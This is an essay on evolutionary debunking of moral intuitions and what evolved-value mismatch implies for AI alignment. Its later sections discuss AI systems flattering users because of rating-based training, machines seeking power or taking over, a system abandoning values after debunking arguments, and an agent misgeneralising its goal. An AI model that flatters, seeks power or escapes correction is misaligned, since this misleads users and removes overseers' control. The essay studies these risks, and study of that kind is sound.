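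In 2005 the philosopher Peter Singer proposed that selection gave people a strong reaction against hitting and pushing, but none against pulling switches, because for most of human history they could kill only at close range. He sees no moral importance in whether a method of killing was available a million years ago. On his view, the reaction to pushing gives people no reason to think that pushing is worse than pulling a switch.

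In 2012 Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek argued more broadly that evolution explains why people believe they should put themselves and their families first, and that this explanation undermines the belief. In their view, selection can't explain the belief that everyone's good matters equally, because acting on it would have led people to help strangers at their families' expense. They concluded that this belief isn't undermined and that it supports utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most good overall. By that standard, loyalty to family fails whenever the same effort would do more good elsewhere.

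Greene (2015) compares moral thinking to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. Automatic reactions are fast and emotional, and they work well in the situations that shaped them. Deliberate reasoning, the manual mode, is slow but can deal with any situation. Greene argues that it would be a "cognitive miracle" if people had reliably good instincts about moral problems that evolution, culture and personal experience have not prepared them for. He concludes that people should rely less on automatic reactions to such problems and more on deliberate reasoning. He thinks this favours some forms of consequentialism, the family of theories, including utilitarianism, that judge actions by their results.

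This is close to the general argument about mismatch, except that Greene counts learning as well as evolution. Evolution didn't prepare anyone to drive a car, but an experienced driver's reactions are good because they have been corrected thousands of times. Nobody has had that kind of practice at nuclear war. In a later reply to the philosopher Peter Railton, who thinks intuition can be flexible and intelligent, Greene says that good intuitions require representative experience and the right kind of training. Powerful technology makes both harder to get, because a single mistake may be too serious to learn from, and the people it harms may be far away or not yet born.

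Greene advises people to trust their intuitions in local, familiar matters and to reason about controversial or large-scale ones. In *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition*, Freiman argues that even someone who accepts utilitarian reasoning about what is right may do best to follow intuition in personal conduct. A father who feels he should comfort his own son first needn't calculate, but a minister deciding where to build hospitals shouldn't start with her home town just because it feels right.

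It's often hard to tell whether a problem is unfamiliar. People have always pushed one another, so the footbridge case is familiar in one way, but a push rarely saves five lives. The advice also doesn't establish that deliberate reasoning leads to consequentialism. A person can reason carefully from the premise that nobody may use another person merely as a means and conclude that the push is wrong.

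### Berker's criticism of the evidence

In a 2001 brain-scanning study, Greene and colleagues reported that people took longer to approve of close-up harms than to disapprove of them. They interpreted the delay as a sign that people who approved had to overcome an emotional reaction. The philosopher Selim Berker objected in 2009 that this comparison averaged answers across very different dilemmas, some of which hardly anyone found difficult.

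An invented example shows how this could mislead. Ten people consider a hard dilemma, and each takes six seconds to answer. Five approve and five disapprove. The same ten then consider whether to murder a boss they dislike, and each disapproves in three seconds. The average approval takes six seconds and the average disapproval takes four, although approving took no longer than disapproving of the same act. Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2009 and found that the reported difference depended on a few dilemmas like the one about the boss.

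Berker also has a more general objection that doesn't depend on response times. Suppose neuroscience shows that people react to whether a harm is close-up. To conclude that they should ignore this reaction, Greene must assume that closeness is morally irrelevant. That is a moral judgement, which neuroscience can't establish and which a person could make without it. This seems right, but psychology can still make a difference, because many people who object to the push may not realise that physical contact is influencing them, and some would change their minds if they knew.

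### Does the argument spread to all values?

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, argues that selective debunking is unstable. It presupposes objective moral truths that our evolved judgments could miss. But anyone who accepts such truths also faces Street's broader argument, which threatens the values that the selective debunker wants to keep.

Utilitarians, for example, usually think that suffering is bad. Natural selection explains that belief at least as easily as it explains partiality to kin, since animals that didn't mind injury would have died young. If this kind of explanation undermines the belief that we should put our families first, it seems to undermine the belief that suffering is bad too. The principle that everyone's good counts equally would survive, but we couldn't use it to decide what to do without some account of what is good for anyone.

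Cofnas adds that the principle of universal benevolence may be open to debunking too. He regards all evolutionary explanations of moral beliefs as speculation about how those beliefs could have arisen. If speculation isn't enough to debunk a belief, Street's argument fails along with Singer's. If it is enough, a plausible evolutionary story would also debunk universal benevolence, and Cofnas offers one.

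Street's argument might also apply beyond morality. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a Harvard handout from a course taught by Berker, discusses the common reply that if the argument refutes realism about reasons for action, it also refutes realism about reasons for belief. Many philosophers find it absurd that what we have reason to believe should depend on our attitudes, so if the argument refutes both kinds of realism, they would rather look for a mistake in it.

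Realists also have third-factor replies, which deny that Street's two answers are the only ones. In 2010 David Enoch proposed a version that assumes survival is usually good. Selection favoured creatures that believed survival was good, because the belief helped them to survive. If the assumption is right, their belief was true, although neither the belief nor its truth caused the other. Survival is the third factor that connects them, because selection promotes it and it is, by assumption, good.

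Street and others object that Enoch assumes a moral truth in order to defend moral knowledge. Realists reply that people can't show their eyesight is reliable without at some point using their eyes. The comparison helps, but people can check their eyesight, unlike their moral judgment, by touch and with instruments. Even if the reply works, it protects some values better than others. The claim that survival is good doesn't support the belief that a brother's survival matters more than a stranger's, so partiality would need its own defence.

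The dispute is still open. Koon (2021) thinks debunking arguments against realism are on fairly firm ground, provided that people should adjust their confidence in a judgement to the evidence about how reliable they are at making it. *Reason monolithism* (2023) finds that a more modest realism, associated with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, escapes Street's dilemma as she stated it but runs into another version.

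Debunking alone probably can't show that the rule of kin loyalty fails morally. An argument that discredits partiality because it evolved also threatens concern about suffering, which is the usual reason for objecting to partiality. A better objection to the official's contract is that strangers lose far more than his brother gains, and that the official took a job that required him to be fair to them.

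### Debunked values and machines

Engineers who want an AI system to act on good values must decide which values those are. Dale and Saad distinguish several kinds of target. A system might do what people prefer, or follow the result of a procedure such as a vote. It might follow a moral principle its designers state outright, such as benefiting all sentient beings. Or it might follow a description, such as "whatever the true moral theory recommends", and work out for itself what that means.

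Debunking arguments could affect all of these choices. If they discredited every moral belief, nobody could know which values to give a machine, and telling it to follow the true moral theory wouldn't help, because deciding to do so is itself a value judgement. Dale and Saad consider such sweeping arguments the least plausible, but more limited ones could still matter. For example, designers who hold a vote must decide whose preferences count, and they might exclude conscious computer programs, if any ever exist. That exclusion would lose some of its support if it came from a bias that evolved because it helped people choose whom to cooperate with.

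Even unsound arguments could also cause trouble, because a machine might accept them. A system trained on human values might first encounter a debunking argument when people are already using it, and then abandon some of those values. Its good behaviour in training would have given no warning. Dale and Saad doubt that engineers could prevent this by removing the arguments from the training data, because the premises are scattered through ordinary writing about biology and ethics, and a capable system could put them together. It might even notice that the arguments are missing and infer that its designers were hiding something that ought to change its values.

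Training a system to accept only the good arguments is also risky. According to one debunking argument, people rank humans above other animals because of tribal tendencies that evolved for other reasons. A system that learned to accept this argument might then discard every other belief with a tribal origin, including what Dale and Saad call "warranted beliefs about the importance of friends and family".

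They conclude that a machine should err toward changing its values too little in response to such arguments. People can correct a system that keeps a mistaken value, but a powerful system that wrongly drops a good one might do irreversible harm. This reasoning holds only if people can correct the system later. If they can't, the same caution would preserve whatever cruelty and prejudice the system had learned from them.

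Their own proposal is a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. They suggest a trial with three copies of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model released in 2023, one trained to argue as a utilitarian, one as a believer in strict moral duties and one as a defender of common sense. They would invent evidence that the human belief in the badness of early death is merely a product of evolution. Then they would ask the models to vote on killing a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without telling them that the person doesn't exist. A single vote against would block the killing.

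The safeguard depends on the members making different mistakes. If each had a one-in-ten chance of falling for a bad argument, independently of the others, all three would fall for it one time in a thousand. But copies of one model share most of their training. If one bad argument in twenty exploited a weakness they all had, they would agree to the killing at least one time in twenty, which is fifty times as often. Dale and Saad allow for other ways of making the members differ, including different designs and training data, and say experiments would have to show how well the safeguard works. They also admit it suits only decisions where doing nothing is safe for a while, which rules out driving on a motorway.

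## Are human values unsafe in a very powerful agent?

Dale and Saad designed their parliament to stop a machine from dropping good human values. Other writers are more worried about a machine that keeps them. They think human values do limited harm only because people have had limited power, and that the same values would be dangerous in an agent nobody could stop. This is step 5 of the general argument, and whether it holds depends on what someone means by an agent "built on human values". The phrase can describe four kinds of agent, and the taste for sugar would have a different effect in each:

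- A person might gain vast power, for example by commanding machines that always obey. He would still like sugar and could have as much as he wanted.
- Engineers might copy human drives into a machine, which would then crave sugar itself, or something that played the same part in its life.
- A machine might learn a list of people's preferences and use it as a target. It wouldn't want any sugar, but it would notice how much people buy and supply more.
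- A machine might aim at what people would want on reflection. It might predict that most people who understood diabetes would prefer to eat less sugar, and help them do that.

### Why power might corrupt a person

Yudkowsky has proposed that people evolved to be corrupted by power. A man who took power in his tribe, married several wives and gave his own children more of the meat would have left more descendants than his rivals. But nobody would have supported him if he had announced that plan, and people aren't perfect liars. Selection would therefore have favoured a man who sincerely believed that the old leaders were corrupt and that he would do better. Once in charge, he would find that he enjoyed power and that his children seemed to deserve more than other people's, even though he had never planned to abuse his position.

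Yudkowsky himself objects that foraging bands tend to be egalitarian, with the adult men stopping any one of them from rising far above the rest. His story would need to be retold to fit the kinds of power that existed in those bands. If leaders like the one he describes were rare, selection had few chances to favour them. In the small-scale societies Boehm surveyed, men who tried to dominate the others took a serious risk.

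There are simpler explanations too. Power helps with almost any goal, so people might enjoy having it without any special adaptation. Petty officials may be capricious because they are bored and nobody stops them. Some tyrants may have held cruel ideals long before they had the means to act on them.

In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky compares a mind biased in its own favour to corrupted hardware. If a man's judgement has this bias, his feeling that everyone would benefit from his seizing power is poor evidence that they would. Suppose seizing power would help the group in 10 cases out of 100. An ambitious man recognises 9 of those, but also believes it would help in 45 of the other 90. He therefore believes it would help in 54 cases and is right in 9 of them, or one in six.

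Yudkowsky concludes that people should follow moral rules, such as not cheating to gain power, even when breaking a rule seems likely to do more good. He still thinks results are what ultimately matter. People get better results by following the rule than by trusting their judgement each time, because it is biased in a known direction. Minds that exaggerated how much their own gains harmed others would need the opposite rule, or they might refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen.

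This advice doesn't depend on the evolutionary explanation. Someone who knew only the history of revolutions could reach the same conclusion, and Yudkowsky remarks elsewhere that George Washington refused a crown without having heard of evolutionary psychology.

### Experiments on people with power

Some of the best-known evidence that power changes people has held up badly. In 2006 Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked some students to write about a time when they had power over someone, and others about a time when someone had power over them. Each student then drew a capital E on their own forehead. A third of the students who had written about having power drew it so that it would look backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12% of the others. The researchers concluded that power makes people less likely to take another person's point of view. But only 57 students took part, and when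 Charles Ebersole and colleagues repeated a test from the same paper in 2016, with students at 20 sites and an online sample, they found no effect.

In 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo assigned students at Stanford University to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison. Some guards became cruel, and he stopped the experiment after six days. In 2019 Thibault Le Texier reported archival evidence that the experimenters had told the guards how to treat the prisoners. Haslam and Reicher set up a similar prison for the BBC and let the guards run it as they liked. Those guards were reluctant to use their authority, and the prisoners eventually overthrew them.

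Experiments in which leaders control real money are more convincing. In a 2015 study, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues let leaders decide how much to pay themselves and their followers. Some options paid the leader more but reduced the group's total. Among 478 participants, those with more followers and a wider choice of options chose selfishly more often. In a second experiment, with 240 people, honest participants behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power over time. More followers can also mean more money to take, which may explain part of the result.

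In a 2014 study outside the laboratory, Raymond Fisman, Florian Schulz and Vikrant Vig compared Indian politicians who won elections with the runners-up. The winners' wealth grew 3 to 5 percentage points a year faster. The gap was larger in more corrupt states and among ministers, so how much politicians gained from office depended on how much they could get away with.

Together these results make it likely that many people take more for themselves when they have power and little supervision. They don't show that an adaptation for corruption is responsible. They also can't show what someone would do with power over the whole world, because every politician and student in these studies had to worry about what someone else might do.

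Some people think that last fact is a reason for hope. Many rulers were cruel because they feared being overthrown or wanted other people's land and labour. Flatterers also misled them, so grain stocks looked healthy on paper while peasants starved. A ruler with perfectly obedient and truthful machines would have no rivals to fear and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing himself. He might become kinder over the centuries, as people sometimes do when they feel safe.

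A very powerful ruler might be generous, but nobody has ever had that much power, so this is a guess. The contest for such power might also favour ruthless people. Generosity would require little sacrifice from such a ruler only if he wanted nothing that conflicted with other people's freedom. A ruler who wanted everyone to share his religion, for example, would still have a reason to coerce them.

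### When machines obey but people aren't ready

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, thinks powerful machines could damage human judgement even while obeying people. Software that learns from examples often makes mistakes on cases unlike those examples, and Dai sees no reason to assume that human value judgements are free of this problem. Helpful machines might give people so much power, or put them in such unfamiliar situations, that people's moral development couldn't keep up.

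He gives the example of a computer game in which creatures that seem conscious have evolved by accident. The player must decide whether it is all right to shut the game down. Saving it first might make a difference, but perhaps not if the player never intends to run it again. It might also matter whether identical copies of the creatures are running on another computer. Few people have reliable feelings about such questions, and leaving the game running when in doubt isn't safe either, because it could use up resources that would do more good elsewhere.

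This mismatch doesn't require greed or cruelty. Even if the player is kind and the machine does exactly as he asks, they could still do something terrible on an enormous scale. This differs from Yudkowsky's account of corruption because strict rules against seizing power wouldn't prevent it.

Dai argues that designers shouldn't start by assuming that people are safe and only the machines need fixing. He sees AI as a chance to correct human weaknesses, either by moving some power to machines designed to be safe or by helping people to reflect. One objection is that reflection can itself be dangerous. A revolutionary whose theory requires him to kill a whole class of people would do better to heed his horror at the idea. Dai came to think that instinct and reasoning should check each other. That seems sensible for mass murder, where the instinct is strong and familiar, but in the computer game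 there may be no clear instinct to consult. Dai has asked for research on how serious these human safety problems are, which nobody has yet measured.

### Drives without their limits

Alexey Turchin, a Russian researcher who studies threats to humanity, argues more broadly that human values developed while society suppressed them, resources were scarce, people could consume only so much, and each value had to compete with the others. He thinks that if engineers extracted one of these values and used it without those limits, it would no longer be safe.

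Turchin gives the example of a fox that gets into a henhouse and kills all the chickens, many more than it can eat, because it never evolved a mechanism for stopping. In 1972, the zoologist Hans Kruuk described similar killing by wild foxes in an English gull colony on very dark nights when the birds stayed on the ground. Normally the rest of a flock escapes as soon as a fox catches one bird, so a fox that keeps attacking whatever is within reach rarely kills too many. Chickens in a henhouse can't escape, so the fox keeps killing.

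However, foxes often bury surplus food and come back for it, so a fox that kills more hens than it can eat at once isn't always making a mistake. The killing is a disaster for the hens and the farmer, but it harms the fox mainly if the farmer shoots it.

Turchin's argument is strongest for a machine whose drives are copied from humans. For example, a machine with human hunger but no gut to signal fullness would have nothing to limit the drive unless its designers added a stopping rule. Turchin also thinks some desires are safe only in pairs. A person who wants to consume more may also want to do less damage to nature, and each wish limits the other. An agent with only the first wish would turn the whole universe into pleasure, and an agent with only the second would recommend that people cease to exist.

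Copying all the drives together would preserve that balance, at least at first. One way to do this is to simulate a whole human brain on a computer, if that ever becomes possible. But the result would be a person who fears death and wants to get ahead, so the evidence on people with power would still apply. Editing the simulation to make it obedient would amount to brainwashing someone into slavery.

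In *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky writes that the tendency to be corrupted depends on particular circuits that evolved for a reason, and would not appear by itself in a well-designed machine built from scratch. He would even accept such a machine's decision to sacrifice one person to save five, though he thinks people should be much more reluctant to trust themselves with that choice. But this assumes that the machine's estimates are accurate, and its designers might find that as hard to check as whether a politician is sincere.

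A machine without human drives could still seek power, because money and computers are useful for almost any large project. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks the risk of machines seeking power for this reason is disturbingly high, but he thinks one of the weaker parts of the case for alarm is the claim that nearly all intelligent agents would do so in dangerous ways. An agent gains less from power if it needs only a little of what it wants, or cares only about the next few hours. People are limited in similar ways because they get full and tired, so removing every human trait from a machine would remove some that make people safer.

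### What happens when a target leaves something out?

Few engineers want a machine to have human cravings. Most proposals are for machines that act on people's preferences without sharing them, as a nurse can bring a patient dinner without being hungry herself. Turchin himself says it would be a mistake to copy human desires literally, since nobody wants a machine to desire sex with people. So even if human drives would be dangerous in a machine, a machine that serves people need not be. The problem with a machine that learns people's preferences is that it may learn only some of them.

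Suppose a woman values both consumption and natural habitat, and scores outcomes by multiplying the amounts of the two. She has 10 units of land to divide between them. Her best option is an even split, which scores 5 × 5 = 25. She then hands the land to a machine programmed with only her preference for consumption. It uses all 10 units for that, which doubles her consumption but leaves no habitat, so her score falls to 10 × 0 = 0.

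With 1,000 units of land, the best score is 500 × 500 = 250,000, and the machine still gets zero. The loss grows with the square of the land available, so a hundred times as much land makes the loss ten thousand times as large. This is Goodhart's law applied to a very powerful machine.

The result depends on multiplying the two amounts. The table compares multiplication with two other ways she might combine them, again with 10 units.

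| How she combines consumption and habitat | Even split | All consumption | Share of value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies them | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Adds their square roots | 4.5 | 3.2 | 71% |
| Adds them | 10 | 10 | 100% |

These shares stay the same however much land there is. If the two goods can replace each other, leaving one out does no harm. The disaster occurs when each is worthless without the other, like a car and its wheels.

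A small error in the target matters much less than an omission. Suppose the machine's target includes both goods but gives consumption slightly too much weight, so it divides the land 6 to 4. The woman's score is 24 instead of 25 with 10 units of land, and 240,000 instead of 250,000 with 1,000 units. Both are 96% of the best result, so more power doesn't always make a slightly wrong target worthless.

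### Is value fragile?

People often leave things out when they say what they want. *Value is Complex and Fragile*, a chapter of an online book by Luke Muehlhauser, describes a man in Oxford who asked an assistant in India to find him a bicycle he could buy that day. She found him bicycles from all over the world. When he asked for local ones, most of them were expensive. When he asked for cheap ones, he got children's bicycles, and when he specified an adult size, he got a list of bicycles that needed repair.

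The chapter also retells Yudkowsky's story of the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that makes a chosen outcome more likely. A man in a wheelchair uses it to get his mother out of a burning building, and a gas explosion throws her body into the air. He turns back time and forbids explosions, but then she falls from a window and breaks her neck. After many more attempts, he asks for her to be sitting beside him, unharmed. Thirteen firemen rush in and one brings her out, but the others, whom the man had not thought to mention, are killed or crippled. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes everything the person values.

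He applies the same reasoning to the long-term future. A machine with nearly all human values except our dislike of repetition could find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. If it cared about how people feel but not about what is true, it might give them the feeling of falling in love or making a discovery when neither had happened. If it cared about discoveries but not experience, it might fill the universe with scientific work that nobody was there to enjoy. "A single blow and all value shatters," he writes, though he adds that not every omission would be so bad.

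Yudkowsky and Turchin therefore agree that a few human values, separated from the rest, would be dangerous in a powerful machine. Turchin recommends approaches that rely less on human values, such as limiting what machines can do. Yudkowsky thinks a future shaped by goals that don't come from human morality would contain almost nothing worthwhile. If he is right, human values are risky in a powerful agent, but leaving them out is worse.

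Carlsmith doubts that value is always so easily lost. He notes that Yudkowsky's examples remove whole categories of value, such as all concern for novelty, and that many small differences may do less damage. The 6-to-4 division of land illustrates the same possibility. Carlsmith adds that some of his friends would approve of a universe that repeated one perfect experience. They may not have thought about it enough, but if they would still approve after reflection, Yudkowsky would have to regard their values as nearly as bad as an alien machine's.

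He also doubts whether a machine needs motives very like ours. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* examines an argument from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that AI systems will acquire strange drives, and that a machine with such drives will make the world worthless to people once it can take over. He finds this worrying, but less so than they do, especially for systems of intermediate ability. If a machine can't take over, people don't need to approve of the world it would most like to create.

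### Learning values from what people do

A machine that learned preferences from behaviour would first have to work out which behaviour shows what people value. In an experiment published in 1973, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent theology students past a man slumped in a doorway. Of those who thought they were late for a talk, 10% stopped to help, compared with 63% of those who had plenty of time. The hurried students probably didn't value other people less. Turchin uses this study to argue that circumstances often explain behaviour better than values do.

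The same actions can also fit many different sets of values. A man who keeps losing at chess may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose. An observer can't tell which from his moves without already having some idea of how well he plays. Similarly, when people buy cakes and then regret it, a machine could treat either the purchase or the regret as the mistake.

Turchin mentions people who enjoy violent games and television dramas. A machine that inferred what they want in the real world from what they do for fun could create a nightmare. It would also have to decide whether to learn from people who are drunk, and justify ignoring them if it didn't. These choices require judging which wishes deserve respect, which the machine can't do from behaviour alone.

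### Could evolutionary psychology define human values?

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about how to make AI systems serve human goals, thinks much of that judgement could come from science. He defines human values as the dispositions about how things should turn out that people evolved as social animals. They include simple tastes, such as liking flowers and mild weather, and moral feelings, such as a sense of fairness. He thinks evolutionary theory can explain why people have these values and predict when they will misfire, so a machine could use it to judge when to be cautious about a preference.

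He compares a machine to a beaver's dam. The dam has no interests of its own, and selection shaped the beaver's building habits for the beaver's benefit. A machine made to serve people should likewise care about their wellbeing and treat its own survival only as a means to that. It would therefore learn from humans that killing people is wrong without concluding that nobody may switch it off.

Dearnaley admits that evolutionary psychology is far from complete and that many of its hypotheses are little more than plausible stories. He also thinks people can rank only some outcomes by their evolved feelings. Killing everyone is clearly wrong by those feelings, but they don't determine how a society should balance freedom against order, and different societies can settle that differently.

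A commenter objected that ambition and the desire to dominate are human values too, and that they would be more dangerous in a machine than the will to survive. The commenter also doubted that evolution would lead to concern for all humanity, since concern for one's own tribe is much older. Dearnaley answered that he meant the moral feelings most people share, and that in a world of eight billion people and nuclear weapons, it makes sense to treat the whole species as the tribe.

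That answer is reasonable, but it isn't a finding of evolutionary psychology. Wanting high status is as common as wanting fairness, so a machine couldn't keep one and drop the other based on how common they are. It would have to consider how each affects other people. And if we use our intelligence to decide to enlarge the tribe, we are correcting the evolved disposition by reasoning about consequences. The theory can help a machine understand why people want what they want, but the machine needs some other basis for choosing which wants to serve.

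Dearnaley reaches a similar point when he discusses sugar. He considers whether machines should let people eat themselves to death, serve the tastes they would have if they had evolved for modern life, or invent better appetite drugs. He thinks evolutionary psychology doesn't really answer this. Where there is no easy fix, he asks instead what people would want if they were wiser.

### What would people want on reflection?

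Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a machine should act on people's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what they would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A machine that took his request literally would give him an empty box. A machine that extrapolated his wish would infer that he would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. It would extrapolate everyone else's wishes in the same way, and act where the extrapolated wishes agreed.

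The general argument about old rules is weakest when applied to this kind of target. The taste for sugar does harm because it doesn't respond to information about diabetes, but the extrapolation starts by supplying that information. The same is true of many feelings about distant strangers. If a woman would care about a flood abroad after meeting its victims, the machine could take that into account even if she never meets them.

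But the proposal works only if the process ends somewhere acceptable, and nobody has shown that it would. Yudkowsky soon regarded his own version as obsolete. Someone must decide how much people should learn, in what order, and which changes count as improvements. A person who grew up with different friends or read different books might end up with a different set of values that is also consistent.

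Carlsmith calls the idea that people would agree with one another after reflection a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". One reason to doubt it is that facts correct mistaken beliefs more reliably than they correct values. An engineer with false beliefs about steel may see her bridge fall down, but if she wants the wrong things, she may get what she wants and never discover an error.

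Agreement on familiar moral questions can also hide large differences. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a track across San Francisco Bay and then separate. Nearly all moral theories forbid stealing from the poor. But a utilitarian who wants as much happiness as possible might fill the universe with blissful minds, while one who wants only to prevent suffering might prefer it empty. The two could work for the same charity all their lives without noticing this difference.

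Reflection under better conditions might reduce some of these problems. Dai has suggested that a machine could take its final instructions from idealised people, such as simulated people living somewhere safe and familiar where nobody can manipulate them. One critic would rather trust real people who have lived through a situation than sheltered people imagining it. Defenders of the idea reply that the idealised people could choose to have whatever experiences they thought they needed. But they might choose badly, and the designers would still have to decide whom to simulate.

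### Trusting no one with everything

Carlsmith questions the idea that any small difference in values would ruin a future in which one agent controls everything, since almost nobody could meet such a strict standard. If the idea were right, no one could trust other people with that control. A man couldn't even trust himself next year, because reading a book or falling in love might permanently change what he wants, so he would have to become dictator immediately. Carlsmith doesn't accept this absurd conclusion, and thinks many people would do far better with such power than an alien machine.

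Carlsmith suggests that much of the danger comes from imagining any agent with total power. People with different values have been able to live together partly because none of them could impose a whole plan on the rest. In another essay, he points out that people learned from Stalin and others to distrust anyone who seeks great power, even for a good purpose, and built traditions of individual rights, open debate and checks on government. He thinks these lessons are easy to lose when people describe the future as a contest between agents that each try to maximise something.

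A balance of power isn't enough to protect people. If many machines shared the world and none of them cared about people, they might make peace with one another and leave people with nothing. People would need some power of their own, or powerful protectors who cared about them. Competition could also lead agents to abandon good values if doing so gave them an advantage. Alexander fears this so much that he wants a single "Gardener" to rule the universe and protect what people value, though he admits that central control risks another Stalin.

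A different objection, from a commenter on Carlsmith's essay, is that if every powerful agent with different values made life worse for everyone else, population growth would be bad for people already alive, because each birth slightly reduces their share of power. Yet few people would expect to be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of eight billion. Newcomers can trade, invent things and obey the same laws. Whether powerful machines would do so depends on how much more powerful they are, whether they band together, and whether they still have any reason to deal with people.

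People can no longer take that last condition for granted if machines replace their labour. Rulers have always needed soldiers and workers, who could desert or go on strike. A ruler whose machines did all the fighting and work could ignore both groups, and so could machines that ruled for themselves.

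## Would trained machines follow rules that fail in the same way?

How machines with that much power would treat people depends on their dispositions, which engineers shape through training rather than write by hand. They train a system such as a language model by gradient descent, which adjusts billions of numbers inside the system in small steps, each in a direction that should improve its score. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of human writing. Its developers then train it further on conversations and tasks, rewarding the responses they prefer.

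A machine could acquire bad rules from the feedback used to train it or by copying people. If a chatbot flatters people, for example, users may have given flattering answers higher ratings during training, so that the chatbot learned to use praise as a proxy for help. Training would then have given it a rule of its own, much as selection gave people a taste for sugar. Or the chatbot may have copied a human disposition from the writing of people who flatter one another. The remedy depends on the source, since removing flattery from the texts wouldn't stop a chatbot from flattering people if it learned to do so from the ratings.

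### From squirrels to machines

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the first possibility in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Squirrels hide nuts without needing to understand that winter is coming. Their ancestors had to survive the winter long before any of them could plan for it, so selection favoured a simple urge to hide nuts.

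Yudkowsky and Soares think that gradient descent, like evolution, tends to keep whatever mechanism most easily improves the score. The people who trained chatbots wanted to reward real help, but their data fitted two aims equally well: doing what is good for the user and getting the user to call the answer helpful. Yudkowsky and Soares believe some systems ended up with something like a basic urge to flatter, which is most harmful when a user is close to psychosis.

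They expect a machine much more intelligent than people to go through a stage with many such shallow drives and to keep some of them. It would then have far more ways to satisfy those drives, as people did once they could make ice cream, and human extinction could be a side effect. They add that any method of growing a mind, rather than designing it, is likely to produce complications nobody foresaw, so their conclusion doesn't require machines to resemble squirrels.

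Flattery is a good example of a proxy diverging from its goal, but it doesn't show how far the two will diverge. The human evidence on eating suggests a partial failure. In Hall's trial, people overate the ultra-processed food but still left much of it. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves note that knowledge of nutrition sometimes overrides cravings.

### Is natural selection like training?

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison between human history and a "sharp left turn", in which a machine's abilities leap ahead and its good behaviour fails to keep up. Human history seems to offer a precedent because people went from stone tools to spacecraft with very little change in their genes.

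Pope attributes that leap to a peculiarity of evolution, in which what an animal learns during its life dies with it and only its genes survive. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second for 20 years, it makes more than 1.2 billion of them in the time natural selection takes to make one. Culture let people pass some of this learning to their children. Even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. Pope argues that AI developers have no such untapped resource, because they already use most of their computing power to train one large model.

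Pope's other argument, which bears more directly on old rules, is that a modern child's brain learns from modern surroundings from birth. He therefore rejects the common picture of evolution training humans on the savannah and then releasing them into the modern world. He regards ancestral and modern humans as two separate training runs, which naturally produced different behaviour. Developers worry instead that one trained machine will behave differently when it meets new conditions.

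This describes learned tastes well, such as a liking for a particular brand of chocolate, but it is less convincing for responses that need little learning. The mayflies that swarmed over black plastic had not grown up among plastic sheets, so a new cue triggered their old response.

Researchers have also produced this kind of failure in machines. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a simple video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Reaching the end and getting the coin had earned the same reward in training, so the agent hadn't been trained to distinguish between them. The failure was much rarer when the researchers placed the coin randomly in about 2% of the training levels. Unlike natural selection, which couldn't prepare foragers for supermarkets, developers can include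 unusual situations in training, provided they think of them and can create them safely.

Pope doesn't claim that AI is safe. He thinks progress could still become very fast if AI systems contribute to AI research or gather their own training data. He considers gathering data the riskier of the two, because a machine that chooses what to learn from could gradually move away from human values.

### Did evolution succeed with humans?

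Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, thinks the human example is encouraging. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he argues that humans have done extremely well by any reasonable measure of what selection favours. There are more than eight billion people and perhaps 300,000 chimpanzees. If intelligence usually made animals stop reproducing, Cannell would expect to find ruins left by other extinct species, such as intelligent dinosaurs.

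Commenters objected that selection favours genes that become more common than their rivals, even if the whole population shrinks. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 10% more young than non-carriers have, but carriers also do damage that reduces everyone's number of young. This reduction reaches 20% once every animal has the gene. The gene still spreads to the whole population, because carriers always have more young than non-carriers. Each animal then has 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 times as many young as animals did before the gene appeared.

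Trees are a real example. A plant with a trunk gains by shading its neighbours, but when every plant has a trunk, they all shade each other and produce less fruit than the bushes they replaced. People who choose to have small families are doing badly if judged by relative frequency, however large the population is.

Whichever measure is right, Cannell relies on a single case. The absence of ruined dinosaur cities suggests that no earlier species reached that stage, so their absence can't show how often reaching it ends well. The human case isn't finished either, since birth rates have fallen below replacement level in much of the world.

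### What was selection selecting for?

Kaj Sotala thinks much of this debate begins with a mistake. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), he imagines breeding 100 moths for a light colour. They carry 120 copies of a gene's light version and 80 of its dark version. All the lightest moths breed, but only some of the others do. If each breeding moth contributes 100 sperm or eggs, the next generation gets 5,400 copies of the light version and 2,600 of the dark. The light version's fitness is 5,400/120 = 45, and the dark version's is 2,600/80 = 32.5.

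These numbers measure how strongly the breeder favoured light moths. But the breeder was selecting for colour, so it would be odd to call fitness the aim. In nature, the favoured trait can also change. Factory soot once favoured dark peppered moths in English cities, and cleaner air later favoured light ones.

Sotala therefore asks whether people still have the particular traits that selection favoured, such as caring for their children, and finds that most do. In a 2022 survey, 78% of respondents had children or wanted them. He also argues that limiting families is not new, since foragers have long done it by infanticide. One study of the Ayoreo people of Bolivia recorded 54 cases in 141 births. On his account, people have always weighed having children against other things they want. A machine that developers consistently trained for one purpose might keep to it even more reliably.

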